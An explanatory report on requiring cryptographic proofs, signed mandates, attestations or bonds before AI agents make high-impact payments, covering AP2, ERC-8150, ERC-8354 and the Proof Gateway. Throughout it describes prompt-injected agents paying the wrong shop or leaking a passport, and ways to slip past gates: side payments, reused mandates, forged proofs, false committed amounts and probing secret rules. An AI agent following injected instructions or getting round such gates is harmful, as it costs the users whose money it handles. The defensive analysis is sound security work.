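# Cryptographic Proofs and Bonds as Conditions for High-Impact AI Agent Actions

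## What it means to demand a proof or a bond before an agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or wallets as well as producing text. People use agents to make payments, send documents and change software. Some of these actions are high-impact, meaning a bad one would cause harm that is large or hard to reverse. Some recent designs allow such an action only after the agent supplies evidence that a machine can check, or after somebody locks up money, called a bond, that they will lose if the action turns out to be misconduct. The program that enforces this condition is the gate. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and can be held responsible for it.

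Suppose a company's purchasing agent can access the company's account and is about to send $10,000 to a supplier. The invoice may be genuine. The agent may also have misread it, a sentence hidden in an email may have redirected the agent (an attack known as prompt injection), or the agent may come from a vendor that earns a commission from this supplier. Most of the designs examine the payment rather than trying to tell these cases apart by looking inside the agent.

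### Four steps

1. The agent proposes the action in a structured form: pay this account $10,000 against this invoice. No money moves yet.
2. The agent presents evidence about the payment, or the operator locks a bond.
3. The gate verifies the evidence by a fixed procedure, or confirms that the bond is in place.
4. The gate executes the payment or refuses it.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate, the Airlock, that accepts an agent's tool call only if it comes with a formal proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. If the proof fails, the call does not run and the agent receives an error message, much as a programmer does from a compiler. In the paper's worked example, which is illustrative and was not tested, a travel agency's agent tries to book a partner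 hotel that has no rating yet, but the contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent cannot find a valid proof because the statement is false. When it requests a rating, the hotel gets a 5, so the booking stays blocked. An email then tells the agent to send the client's passport to a stranger's address, and that call also fails for lack of a valid proof.

Checking has to come before execution, because a monitor that only reacts to actions would catch the problem after the $10,000 was gone. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for coding agents, intercepts each request to the operating system before the system acts on it, so a denied operation never takes effect. Approval doesn't guarantee success, since the bank's server may fail after the request is approved. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such permissions, therefore counts an approved attempt against the agent's quota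 even when the outcome is unknown.

Almost anyone except the agent can run the gate. If the operator runs it, the gate protects the operator from its own agent, but outsiders have to trust the operator. A bank, a third party that both sides trust, or a blockchain can also run it. In *Agenra*, the agent may ask for execution but may not edit the policy (the machine-checkable rule that says which actions are allowed) or issue approvals, and the whole path from check to execution needs protection from tampering.

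### What the gate can check

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer combines the private key with a message to compute a short string. Anyone with the public key can check that the string fits that exact message, and forging one without the private key is computationally infeasible. If somebody changes $10,000 to $100,000, or alters one digit of the account number, the check fails. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that blockchain payments already depend on this, because a transfer needs a signature from the key that controls the source account. The signature itself does not show who used the key. If the purchasing agent holds it, a valid signature shows that the agent signed, but not whether a human approved.

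A commitment is a short value that fixes hidden data, so that its owner cannot later change the data unnoticed. It is usually made with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Suppose the company keeps a confidential list of approved suppliers. It hashes the list together with a random number and gives the result to the gate. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely lists and hashing them to find a match. If the company later adds a supplier, the new list's hash will not match the one it gave the gate.

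To use the hidden list without opening it, the company needs a zero-knowledge proof: a proof that a statement about hidden data is true which reveals nothing else about the data. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalised the idea in 1985, according to IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof*. Write *x* for what the gate can see (the commitment, the payee, the amount) and *w* for what it cannot (the list and the random number). The prover shows that *x* and *w* together satisfy a fixed relation, in this case "the list matches the commitment and the payee is on the list". Such a proof system has three properties:

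- Completeness: if the payee is on the list, an honest prover's proof passes.
- Soundness: if the payee is not on the list, no cheating prover can get a proof accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the gate learns nothing about the list beyond the fact that this payee is on it. The formal test, which the glossary *Zero-Knowledge (ZK)* sets out, is that a simulator with access to *x* alone could have produced a transcript indistinguishable from the real one.

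Only soundness protects the account. Completeness lets honest payments go through, and zero knowledge keeps the company's secrets private. Many systems with "zk" in their names do not use this secrecy. Allen and colleagues point out that zkRollups, blockchain systems that bundle many transactions into one proof, rely only on the proof being short and taking much less computation to check than repeating the original work. A gate also benefits from proofs that take little computation to check.

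Soundness also covers only the stated relation. If a bribed employee adds a fraudster to the supplier list before the company commits to it, the proof still passes. Soundness doesn't provide source integrity, which means that the data a proof is about are true or, more weakly, that they came from the named source. Allen and colleagues say that oracles, the services that feed outside data to blockchains, can establish which website a weather report came from but not that it rained. Likewise, a proof that the invoice came from the supplier's server doesn't show that the supplier delivered anything.

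Hardware can also provide evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the owner of the machine. It can issue an attestation, a statement signed with the TEE's hardware key that identifies the program it is running. The company's bank could then require that an agreed invoice-checking program examine the $10,000 payment, even on a machine the bank has never seen. Ciliberto and colleagues use attestation for the gate. Anyone may host an Airlock because the parties check which software is running before they sign. Unlike a purely mathematical proof, attestation requires the bank to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

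A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and moves them by fixed rules. The company could place $10,000 in digital dollars in a contract that releases the money only when it receives a valid signature or proof. The contract's inputs are public by default, and users pay for each step of its computation because every validator (a computer that helps maintain the blockchain) repeats it. Checks that require a lot of computation are therefore usually run elsewhere, and the contract verifies a short proof of the result.

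*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines escrow as an arrangement in which a third party keeps the buyer's payment and releases it only when agreed conditions hold. Here, the third party would hold the $10,000 until the goods arrive. A bond, also called stake or collateral, is additional money that someone locks before the action and forfeits for defined misconduct. If the vendor of the purchasing agent locks $3,000 before the transfer, the company can dispute the payment during a challenge window, before the result becomes final. An adjudicator (a person, a committee or a program) decides the dispute, and if the vendor loses, it forfeits all or part of the $3,000, which is called slashing.

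### Preventing, deterring and compensating

Discussions of agent safety often conflate prevention, deterrence and compensation. Prevention stops a bad payment before it leaves the account. Deterrence gives anyone who could cause or allow the payment a reason not to. Compensation repays the victim some of the money after it has left the account.

Requiring a proof prevents any payment that lacks a valid one, whatever is wrong with the agent. A bond deters bad payments and compensates for them, but it does not check the payment itself. Once the vendor has locked its $3,000, the payment can proceed whether the invoice is genuine or fraudulent. A bond requirement does shut out agents with no backer, but only because they lack funds.

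Deterrence works on people and companies. Ciliberto and colleagues remark that legal obligations would not by themselves give an agent a reason to care about breaking them, and the same is true of a deposit. An agent acting on an injected instruction does not take the $3,000 into account. But a large enough bond can influence the vendor weeks earlier, when it decides how thoroughly to test the agent and how much access to request.

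Compensation has plainer limits. A $3,000 bond against a $10,000 loss leaves the company $7,000 short, and the company recovers even the $3,000 only if the rules require forfeited money to be paid to the injured party rather than destroyed. Money also cannot undo some harms, such as the leak of a passport scan, and Ciliberto and colleagues base their case for prevention on harms of this kind.

Hua and colleagues, by contrast, argue that because agents behave stochastically, technical safeguards can offer only probabilistic reliability, so users need an enforceable promise of reimbursement for the failures that remain. This argument is convincing for training and other safeguards inside the model, but less so for a gate, which refuses every payment that lacks a valid proof, however erratic the agent is. A gate still leaves some failures, because it enforces only the policy as written, and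 *Agenra* states explicitly that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from that policy. If the policy doesn't require that the goods have arrived, the $10,000 payment can go out with a valid proof even when they haven't. Compensation is useful in such cases, provided the bond's terms are broader than the policy that failed.

### Where the two ideas come from

The demand for a proof before execution comes from research on programming languages. In 1997, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described how a computer could safely run a program from a source it does not trust. The recipient publishes a safety policy, the producer attaches to the program a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient checks the proof with a small, fast checker before running the program. Finding the proof may be hard, but the producer does that work. The recipient has to trust only the checker and the soundness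 of its own policy. Altered code usually fails the check, and if it passes, it is still safe. Necula's method needed one proof per program, however many times the program ran. An agent has no fixed program to certify in advance, so the Airlock requires a new proof with every call.

Bonds are older than cryptographic proofs and come from commerce. Hua and colleagues give the example of the performance bond in construction, where a surety (a guarantor, often an insurer) bears the loss if the contractor's project fails, runs late or has defects. Proof-of-stake blockchains use a deposit instead of a guarantor's promise. Validators lock up funds, earn fees for honest work, and lose part of the deposit if they cheat, a penalty called slashing.

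### No other route

A gate works only if the agent has no other way to carry out the action. If the purchasing agent also has the bank password, or can reach a card number saved in a browser, even a perfect proof checker cannot stop it from paying without a proof. A bond similarly fails if its terms cover only payments made through the gate.

The payment ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* shows exactly where the guarantee breaks. The company sets a total budget *B*. Before each payment the gate writes an entry in a ledger reserving the amount *q*, and only then asks the payment provider for an instruction with that limit. For every instruction,

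amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount reserved.

Total charges therefore cannot exceed total reservations. If *b* is the total already reserved, the agent has to prove only that *b* + *q* ≤ *B*. With a budget of $25,000 and $12,000 reserved, the $10,000 payment brings the total to $22,000 and passes. A second such payment would bring it to $32,000, which is over budget, so no proof exists. The gate must reserve the money before an instruction is issued. If it recorded spending only when receipts arrived, issued instructions would not count against the budget until then. The provider must also enforce the limit on charges. If it allows charges to exceed the limit by some tolerance, the gate must reserve that tolerance too.

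If the agent issues one instruction directly, that instruction has a limit but no reservation. The second inequality is then false, and the company can overspend even though every proof the gate accepted was valid. Ciliberto and colleagues consider whether the gate could include such side payments in its model of what might happen. If the model includes breaches that the agent could cause at any moment, no proposed payment is provably safe, so the gate refuses them all. Even this larger model does not cover a side payment that leaves no trace in the gate's records. They conclude that the system has to restrict the agent's actual access, for instance by keeping the payment credentials where only the gate can use them.

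A gate's position determines how many routes to an action it covers. *Kairos* (2026) observes that a check at the level of tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. An agent that can run arbitrary code may reach the bank without declaring a payment. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor at the boundary where data enter and leave the machine, and closes every other channel. Security engineers call this kind of checker a reference monitor and require that it run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse in full.

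The requirement is hard to add to an existing system. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) told the US Air Force that a system not designed for security from the start was unlikely to become secure through later changes. Adding the requirement to the purchasing agent later would mean at least finding and revoking every credential that can already move the company's money.

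## Proof that a payment is the one the user approved

A gate can require evidence that the user approved this particular payment. It then compares what the agent asks for with what the user signed, and doesn't have to judge whether the payment is sensible. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which does this for cards and other payment methods, in September 2025. ERC-8150 does it on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, the label for proposed application standards.)

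The same case can test both. A user approves a $200 payment to shop A for a pair of shoes. Text planted on a web page then manipulates the agent into trying to pay shop B.

### AP2 when the user is present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it counts every language model in the payment path as a possible attacker. Ordinary deterministic code has to carry out each check. The user gives approval on a "Trusted Surface", a screen in a wallet app or browser, for example, that no language model may control. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who signs and who verifies:

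1. The agent fills a basket at shop A. The shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the $200 price.
2. The agent drafts two authorisations, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the shop's signed checkout and a hash of it. The Payment Mandate contains the same hash, the payee, the amount and the card or account to charge.
3. The Trusted Surface displays both to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example. It then signs them.
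4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the Credential Provider, the company that holds the user's card details. That company verifies the mandate and releases a payment token for this transaction only.
5. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to shop A. The shop compares the hash with its own checkout, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that checkout before taking the money.

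The shared hash ties the payment to the basket without the Credential Provider having to see it. Finally, the shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A mandate doesn't have to be signed with the user's own key. AP2 has two versions, both with examples in its documentation. In one, the user holds a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, and signs with the credential's key. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key after the user consents. The shop then relies on that company's word that the user agreed, and the company must keep the key out of the agent's reach.

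If the manipulated agent changes the payee in the mandate from A to B, the signature no longer matches and the Credential Provider refuses to release a token. If the agent instead takes the unaltered mandate to shop B, the hash still belongs to A's checkout. An honest shop B would notice this, but a dishonest one has no reason to check. Protection then depends on the Credential Provider, the card network and the payment processor. If B acts as its own processor, which AP2 allows, only the Credential Provider and the card network remain.

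### AP2 when the user is absent

Some purchases have to wait until a condition is met, such as the price of a pair of shoes falling below $100. For these, the user signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase instead of a finished basket. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its private key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The shop receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates, and the payment companies receive the open and closed Payment Mandates. Each verifier checks both signatures and then tests the purchase against every limit. It must treat any limit it does not recognise as failed, and it can ask for the user's direct approval.

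AP2 defines limits on the shop, the items, the amount, the payment method, the date, the number of repeat purchases and the total budget. The documentation's sample allows one shoe model from one shop for up to $200 and expires after an hour, and the agent buys the shoes for $199. An open mandate can also store its approved shops as hashes with random numbers mixed in, so that the agent reveals only the entry it needs. The agent cannot widen its permission by hiding entries, because the shop it buys from must be among those revealed.

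If the user listed shop A as the only payee, a closed mandate for shop B fails, even though the agent's signature on it is genuine.

Repeated use is harder to stop. Suppose the manipulated agent opens two separate $200 checkouts at shop A and signs a closed mandate for each. Each mandate satisfies the limits when a verifier checks it alone. AP2 forbids the agent to present a second mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. The documentation suggests that deterministic code should guard the agent's key and check each mandate before signing. Credential Providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the software closest to the manipulated model. If that software is badly built, the user can lose $400. A budget limit does require a verifier to keep a running total, but AP2 defines that limit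 for mandates meant for repeated use.

If the user complains afterwards, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence. A card network could compare the signed checkout with the complaint to help decide who bears the loss. The AP2 specification does not define a procedure for resolving disputes.

### ERC-8150: one contract checks everything

ERC-8150 gives the checking to a single smart contract. In the account by Cheng and Liang, the user first permits this contract, and not the agent, to move the user's tokens. The user then signs a bundle:

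*bundle* = (chain, nonce, expiry, payer, list of transfers)

Each transfer consists of a token, a recipient and an amount. The shoe purchase has one transfer, which sends 200 USDC (a token meant to be worth one dollar) to shop A's address. The wallet computes the hash *C* = H(*bundle*), and the user signs *C*. Cheng and Liang recommend a signing format that lets the wallet display the fields legibly.

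The agent now writes the call data, the encoded instructions that the contract will run, here a transfer of 200 USDC from the user to shop A. Let *D* = H(*calls*). The agent needs two to five seconds to generate a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

There is a bundle whose hash is *C*, and its transfers, encoded as calls, have the hash *D*.

The bundle is the hidden input. *C*, *D*, the payer, nonce, expiry and chain are public because the contract needs them for its checks. The contract verifies the proof and checks that the payer's key signed *C*. It also hashes the calls it is about to run and compares the result with *D*; otherwise the agent could attach a valid proof about shop A to a call that pays shop B. If every check passes, the contract makes all the transfers, undoing the whole batch if any transfer fails.

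Three fields protect against replay, meaning a second use of the same approval. The nonce is a number that the contract accepts only once. The chain identifier stops anyone from reusing the signature on another blockchain. The expiry limits how long the agent can wait to use the approval. The contract has to enforce the expiry because a proof has no access to the current time.

If the manipulated agent changes the recipient in the calls to shop B, *D* changes, and the agent cannot prove that the new calls come from the signed bundle. If it keeps the old proof, the hash of the new calls doesn't match. If it writes a new bundle with B in it, *C* changes and the user's signature no longer matches. Submitting the genuine payment to A a second time fails because the nonce has already been used. The agent can still delay the payment until the approval expires, or never submit it.

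### What the zero-knowledge proof adds

In this design the proof adds very little to an ordinary signature. The contract can read every token, recipient and amount in the bundle from the calls it receives, and it also has the other four values. It could therefore rebuild the bundle, hash it and check the user's signature on the hash. A payment to shop B would fail that check as surely as it fails the proof.

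The proof doesn't keep the payment secret either, because an ordinary Ethereum token publishes the payer, recipient and amount of every transfer. In the competing proposal *ERC-8366* (August 2026), junbeomlee objects that ERC-8150 keeps no parameters private, which is correct for the transfers that Cheng and Liang describe. The payment also doesn't need to be hidden from the user, who signed the bundle. In *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad likewise place ERC-8150 among designs in which authority comes from a specific grant that someone signed in advance.

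Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Cheng and Liang estimate a fixed cost of about 345,000 gas plus about 65,000 per transfer. The single payment for the shoes would take about 410,000 gas, 84% of it fixed. Ten transfers would take about 995,000 gas, 35% of it fixed. In *ERC-8150*, the forum thread that introduced the proposal, vincentcaptain estimates that verification would take 200,000 to 500,000 gas and asks whether users would accept that. A developer in the thread called it steep for one payment but reasonable for a batch. By comparison, Ethereum charges 3,000 gas to recover the signer from an ordinary signature, and hashing a short bundle adds little.

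Relying on a proof also creates a new way for a wrong payment to go through. Cheng and Liang recommend a proof system called Groth16, which, as junbeomlee notes, needs a trusted setup for each circuit (the program that defines what a proof must show). Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs. The contract relies on the circuit to check that the payment goes to the shop the user approved, so a forged proof or a bug in the circuit could let an agent with the user's signature for shop A pay shop B. A contract that makes this check directly may also have bugs, but it needs no trusted setup.

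A proof is worth using when the contract cannot check the condition itself, for instance because the user's price limit is secret. The next section covers proofs about general rules of that kind. If the rules are public, the contract can check them without a proof. In *ERC-8196*, another Ethereum proposal, the owner registers a policy on the blockchain, the agent signs each action in the ordinary way, and the wallet contract checks the action against the policy.

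### Exact approval against the agent's discretion

Cheng and Liang argue that approving every transaction defeats the purpose of having an agent. ERC-8150 reduces the number of approvals by batching payments. In their example, a user pays three merchants 10, 150 and 35 USDC with one signature. But the user has to know every recipient and amount before signing. If shop A raises the price to $201, or another shop offers the shoes for $180, the agent must ask for a new signature.

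This restriction excludes much of what Cheng and Liang want agents to do. They mention rebalancing investments, where the right amounts depend on prices at the moment of trading, but the proposal covers only token transfers. Its developers replied in the thread that they were working on swaps. In the last comment, someone asks whether the circuit could verify a looser instruction, such as a swap of up to a given amount with a limit on the loss on price. That would give the agent some choice, so the transaction would no longer have to match the instruction exactly.

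An AP2 open mandate already gives the agent such a choice. The table shows increasingly broad approvals for the shoes, assuming the verifiers accept only one purchase.

| What the user approves | What the agent can choose | What a manipulated agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| This checkout at shop A, $200 | When to submit it | Fail to buy the shoes |
| These shoes, shop A, up to $200 | When to buy | Pay $200 just before a sale |
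| Anything at shop A, up to $200 | The items too | Buy $200 of unwanted goods |
| Anything anywhere, up to $200 | The shop too | Pay $200 to shop B |

In the last row, every signature is valid and every limit holds, so AP2 would allow the payment to shop B. AP2 does not require an open mandate to include a list of shops.

AP2's limits, which it claims strictly bound the worst case, cap the amount of each purchase but give less assurance that the purchase is what the user wanted. One of AP2's own examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price cap is easy to check, but "near the main stage" has to be turned into a list of acceptable ticket identifiers or a new kind of limit with its own checking procedure. Otherwise, the agent can spend $1,000 on bad seats with a valid mandate. The seller also supplies the item identifiers, so a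 dishonest shop can put an approved identifier on different goods.

Exact approval can still fail because the agent usually drafts what the user signs. In AP2, the agent assembles the mandates, and the ERC-8150 thread describes users signing off on an agent's batch. A manipulated agent can put shop B in the draft, and the user can then catch it only by reading the screen. Attackers have also obtained approvals by falsifying the screen, as a later section describes.

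Exact approval is better than an open mandate for high-impact payments. Confirming once more is a small inconvenience compared with a mistaken $10,000 transfer, especially on a blockchain, where nobody can reverse the payment. A user who wants an agent to buy groceries every week may reasonably prefer an open mandate limited to one shop, with a low spending cap and a short expiry.

### Status and use

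PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The launch version had separate intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2, which the payments vendor Eco dates to April 2026, reorganised these into the open and closed pairs described above. Google has since handed the specification to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are continuing its development.

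Sixty firms support AP2, but that does not show that it is in use. Its August 2026 documentation offers sample agents that imitate payment providers and gives no figures for real purchases. According to the documentation, AP2 is expected to become critical "in the near future", once users delegate purchases to agents. The documentation also still has errors in how it presents spending limits. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, and the full sample mandate uses 20000 for $200, but the example for the field itself is 100.50. Two developers who copied different examples could set limits that differ by a factor of 100 for the same intended amount.

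ERC-8150 is at an earlier stage. junbeomlee listed it in August 2026 among proposals still under review. Its thread on Ethereum Magicians, the forum where developers discuss such proposals, had seven replies and 270 views by June 2026, with no activity since 11 March. The thread for ERC-8183, a proposal for agent commerce, had 291 replies at that time. The ERC-8150 thread contains design questions and offers of help, but no report of a deployed contract and no comparison with a plain signature check. Allen and colleagues ask the crypto industry for this kind of evidence. They want it to measure the benefits of agent payments over centralised alternatives instead of demonstrating again that such payments are feasible.

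## Proof that an action satisfies a policy

A gate sometimes has to apply a rule to data that it should not see. For example, a bank's risk department may have to confirm that a client's order is within the client's limit but doesn't need to know the order's size. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a gate for such cases, the Proof Gateway, and reports measurements from a working prototype.

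Gopalakrishna observes that today the agent preparing an order usually either sends the whole order to the agent that checks risk, or writes that it has checked the amount itself. Sending the whole order discloses too much, because its size is the client's personal data and EU law limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires. The written assurance doesn't protect against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls what the agent writes can make it write the assurance too.

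### Proving that a hidden amount is under a limit

In Gopalakrishna's case study, the order is for $7.35 million and the limit is $10 million. In cents, the amount is *v* = 735,000,000 and the limit is *cap* = 1,000,000,000. A program next to the order data, the prover, picks a random number *r* and publishes a commitment to the amount:

*C* = *vG* + *rH*

*G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two such points or multiply one by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly recover the multiplier from the result. The random number protects *v* from guessing, as it did for the hashed supplier list.

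Pedersen commitments like this one also allow arithmetic on hidden numbers. The gate computes *cap*·*G* − *C* without knowing *v*. The result is a commitment to the unused part of the limit, *d* = *cap* − *v*. The prover then gives a zero-knowledge proof that *v* and *d* both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. Here *d* is 265,000,000, so an honest prover succeeds.

For an order of $12.5 million, *d* would be −250,000,000. The arithmetic has no negative numbers. It wraps around at a very large prime, as a clock wraps around at twelve, so *d* becomes a number with more than 70 digits. The prover cannot show that this number is in the range. The proof has to cover *v* as well, because otherwise a "negative" order would pass.

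The same method can show that a hidden balance covers a public payment. The prover commits to the balance, the gate subtracts the payment, and the prover shows that the remainder is not negative.

### One order and one version of the rule

The Proof Gateway issues a new context for each request to prevent anyone from copying the proof for the $7.35 million order and attaching it to another order. The context contains a nonce, the order's reference number, the rule's name and version, the identities of both agents and the time.

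In an interactive proof, the verifier sends the prover a random number, called the challenge, and only a prover who knows the hidden data can answer correctly. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the challenge with a hash, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. The Proof Gateway adds the context to the proof by including it in this hash.

Gopalakrishna gives an example of a simple proof with tiny numbers. The prover knows the secret *x* = 7 and has published *y* = 2⁷ = 13, where all results are remainders after division by 23. It picks *w* = 3 and publishes *a* = 2³ = 8. The challenge is *e* = 5. The prover answers with *z* = *w* + *ex* = 38, which reduces to 5 because exponents repeat after 11. The verifier tests whether

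2^*z* = *a* · *y*^*e*

and gets 9 on both sides. Now suppose that somebody attaches this proof to another order, whose context hashes to 6 instead of 5. The left side is still 9, but the right side becomes 2, so the verifier rejects the proof.

A governance team, rather than the agents, writes the rules and signs every version. If agents could register rules, a manipulated agent could register a limit of 2³¹ cents, about $21 million, and truthfully prove that it complied. The gateway checks the team's signature when the team publishes a rule and each time the gateway reads one. A proof made for version 1 of a rule cannot pass as a proof for version 2.

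### What the prototype showed

Gopalakrishna ran the prototype on a single virtual processor core with 4 GB of memory. The faster of its two versions uses Bulletproofs, a type of range proof that needs no trusted setup. For one statement about a 32-bit number, the proof was 608 bytes and took a median of 6.2 milliseconds to generate and 1.0 to verify. A simpler Python version, meant for inspection rather than use, took about 750 milliseconds for each step and produced 28 kilobytes.

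The limit check needs two such statements, one for *v* and one for *d*. By the paper's size formula, a combined proof would take 672 bytes, slightly more than the 608 bytes for one statement. Gopalakrishna timed the complete process, from looking up the rule to writing the log entry, only with the Python version, where it took 1.5 seconds. The time with Bulletproofs is estimated from the parts of the process, but even three times that estimate would add little to the time a language model needs to propose the order.

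The eleven adversarial experiments, which include one honest run for comparison, all ended as intended:

| Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Honest order under the limit | Proof accepted |
| $12.5 million order through the normal interface | Prover generates no proof |
| Flip one bit of a proof, or swap two commitments | Gateway rejects both |
| Reuse a proof with another nonce | Gateway rejects it |
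| Reuse a proof with another rule version | Gateway rejects it |
| Publish a rule unsigned, or signed with the wrong key | Registry rejects both |
| Edit an old log entry | The log's chain of hashes no longer matches |
| Commit to 2 where the proof requires 0 or 1, with 2,000 forgery attempts | No forgery passes |

Gopalakrishna also sent orders to a test server through two common agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Over the Model Context Protocol, the server rejected an order with no proof and another whose proof was valid but belonged to a different order.

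The 2,000 failed forgeries are weak evidence, because a proof system could resist that many random attempts and still be easy to break for someone who knew how. Gopalakrishna calls them a sanity check and relies on the published security proofs of the underlying methods. The tests of reused proofs and unsigned rules are more informative, since they cover the parts the Proof Gateway adds. But all of these tests come from the developer's own test suite, and none gives the prover a false amount.

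The proofs also don't hide how often agents request them. A burst of limit checks reveals that a client is trading, even if every amount stays secret.

### ERC-8354: a secret policy

The Proof Gateway hides the data and shows the rule to everyone involved. ERC-8354, a draft Ethereum standard from July 2026, does the reverse. Fatonie and colleagues compare it to fraud screening on a corporate expense card. The card network applies its own rules to every purchase, changes them without asking anyone to sign again, and keeps them secret so that criminals can't use them to avoid detection.

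The organisation that keeps the rules hashes the complete ruleset and registers the hash on Ethereum. Each version has its own entry, which nobody may overwrite. An auditor who later receives the rules in confidence can hash them and confirm that they were in force on a given date. A short ruleset must include some random data so that nobody can guess the rules and check the guess against the hash.

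When an agent proposes an action, the organisation's software evaluates it and issues a verdict with a zero-knowledge proof. The verdict has nine public fields:

- the agent's identifier and the one address that may use the verdict;
- the organisation's identifier and a hash that covers the registered ruleset;
- a commitment to the action, which hashes the blockchain, organisation, agent, recipient contract, amount, call data and a counter;
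- an expiry time and a nullifier, a number that allows only one use;
- the decision (allow or deny) and its kind: allowed, refused by a rule, permitted by no rule, or impossible to evaluate.

The proof shows that the hidden ruleset matches the registered hash and that evaluating it on this action gives this decision. The proved program is general and can read any ruleset. If the rules were part of the program, every weekly rule change would require a new verification key on every blockchain that uses the system.

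The gate is a smart contract. It recomputes the action commitment from the call it is about to make, checks the verdict and the proof, marks the nullifier as used, and makes the call. The action is public because it runs on a public blockchain. A denied action normally stays private, but only because nobody submits it.

An agent that can request verdicts freely could also uncover secret rules by testing different amounts and seeing which pass. About 20 requests are enough to find a secret limit between zero and $1 million to the nearest dollar. Zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent this, so the organisation would have to restrict or monitor requests.

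Secrecy also makes bad rules harder to notice. Fatonie and colleagues warn that an organisation could commit to a policy that allows everything, and its proofs would still verify. A program that consistently misapplies the rules would also produce valid proofs. A rejected agent cannot tell whether the rule was harsh or the organisation applied it wrongly. The main safeguard is disclosure to an auditor, and Fatonie and colleagues advise treating an organisation that refuses to show its rules to anyone as unaccountable.

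The draft's tests of the gate use a mock verifier in place of the real proof check. They show that the contract handles expiry, reuse and withdrawn rules correctly, but they don't test the cryptography. A separate proof program has its own tests.

### Authorisation is not execution

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, set out in general terms what a proof of permission has to establish. They define a relation *R*(*x*, *w*) between a public statement *x* and hidden data *w*:

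*x* = (agent identifier, *h*_q, *h*_c, policy identifier, nonce, time)

*w* = (agent's secret key and random number, private attributes, request *q*, context *c*)

The context covers circumstances that may affect permission, such as the risk level or whether the agent is working in a test system. *R*(*x*, *w*) equals 1 only if four conditions hold:

1. **Agent:** the secret key and random number match the public identifier. Otherwise another agent could use the proof.
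2. **Request:** the hash of *q* is *h*_q. Otherwise a proof for reading a file could authorise deleting it.
3. **Context:** the hash of *c* is *h*_c. Otherwise a permission for the test system could work in the live one.
4. **Policy:** the policy returns "yes" for the private attributes, *q* and *c*. Otherwise the proof would have nothing to do with permission.

The gate checks the nonce and the time separately, as the ERC-8150 contract does.

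A valid proof means that the request in the proof satisfied the policy, not that the agent's software then carried out that request. In Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's notation, Verify(*x*, *π*) = 1 does not imply *q*_executed = *q*_authorised. The circumstances may also change between the check and the action. For example, an account may hold $12,000 when an agent proves that the account can cover a $10,000 payment, but only $7,000 a minute later because another payment has gone out.

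How serious this is depends on who executes the action. An ERC-8354 gate checks the verdict and makes the matching call in one transaction, so nobody can substitute another call in between. A gateway that only returns "allow" has less control over what is executed. In the trading example, the proof refers to the order by its reference number, and the risk agent never sees the amount. The system that sends the order to the market has to know the amount, so it could check the amount against the commitment. Without that check, somebody could raise the amount after approval and the larger order would go out.

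Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also built a prototype of part of their relation, which checks the agent, the planned actions and one fixed policy, but not the context or the execution. Generating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 309, including the time to start the command-line tools. They say that a full security proof and an independent audit of the proof program are still missing.

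### Valid proofs about false data

If a manipulated agent supplies the number for the limit check, it can commit to one dollar for an order of $12.5 million and still get a valid proof. Gopalakrishna considers this lack of source integrity a more important limitation than the cost of proofs.

The preferred remedy is to run the prover next to the order database, so the agent never handles the amount, and to have the database sign the commitment. If the prover must run next to the agent, the database can sign the data it sends, but the agent then sees the amount. Gopalakrishna also links the proof to a hardware attestation, which has so far been tested only with a mock authority.

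If the database can sign commitments, it could also compare the amount with the limit itself and sign a statement such as "order 4711 satisfies version 1 of the rule". For a single company that trusts its own database, this would do nearly everything the proof does, with much simpler cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the source signs data before anyone knows what it will be used to prove. A bank could sign a customer's balance once, and the customer could then prove to several sellers that the balance covers their prices, without showing them the balance or telling the bank about the purchases.

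o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* names three conditions that should hold together before such proofs are worth their cost: an outsider who doesn't trust the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive, and agents delegate work to each other. o1Labs develops this technology, so its advice not to use it elsewhere is notable. Gopalakrishna's main setting, one company with several departments, clearly meets only the last two.

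### Proving where web data came from

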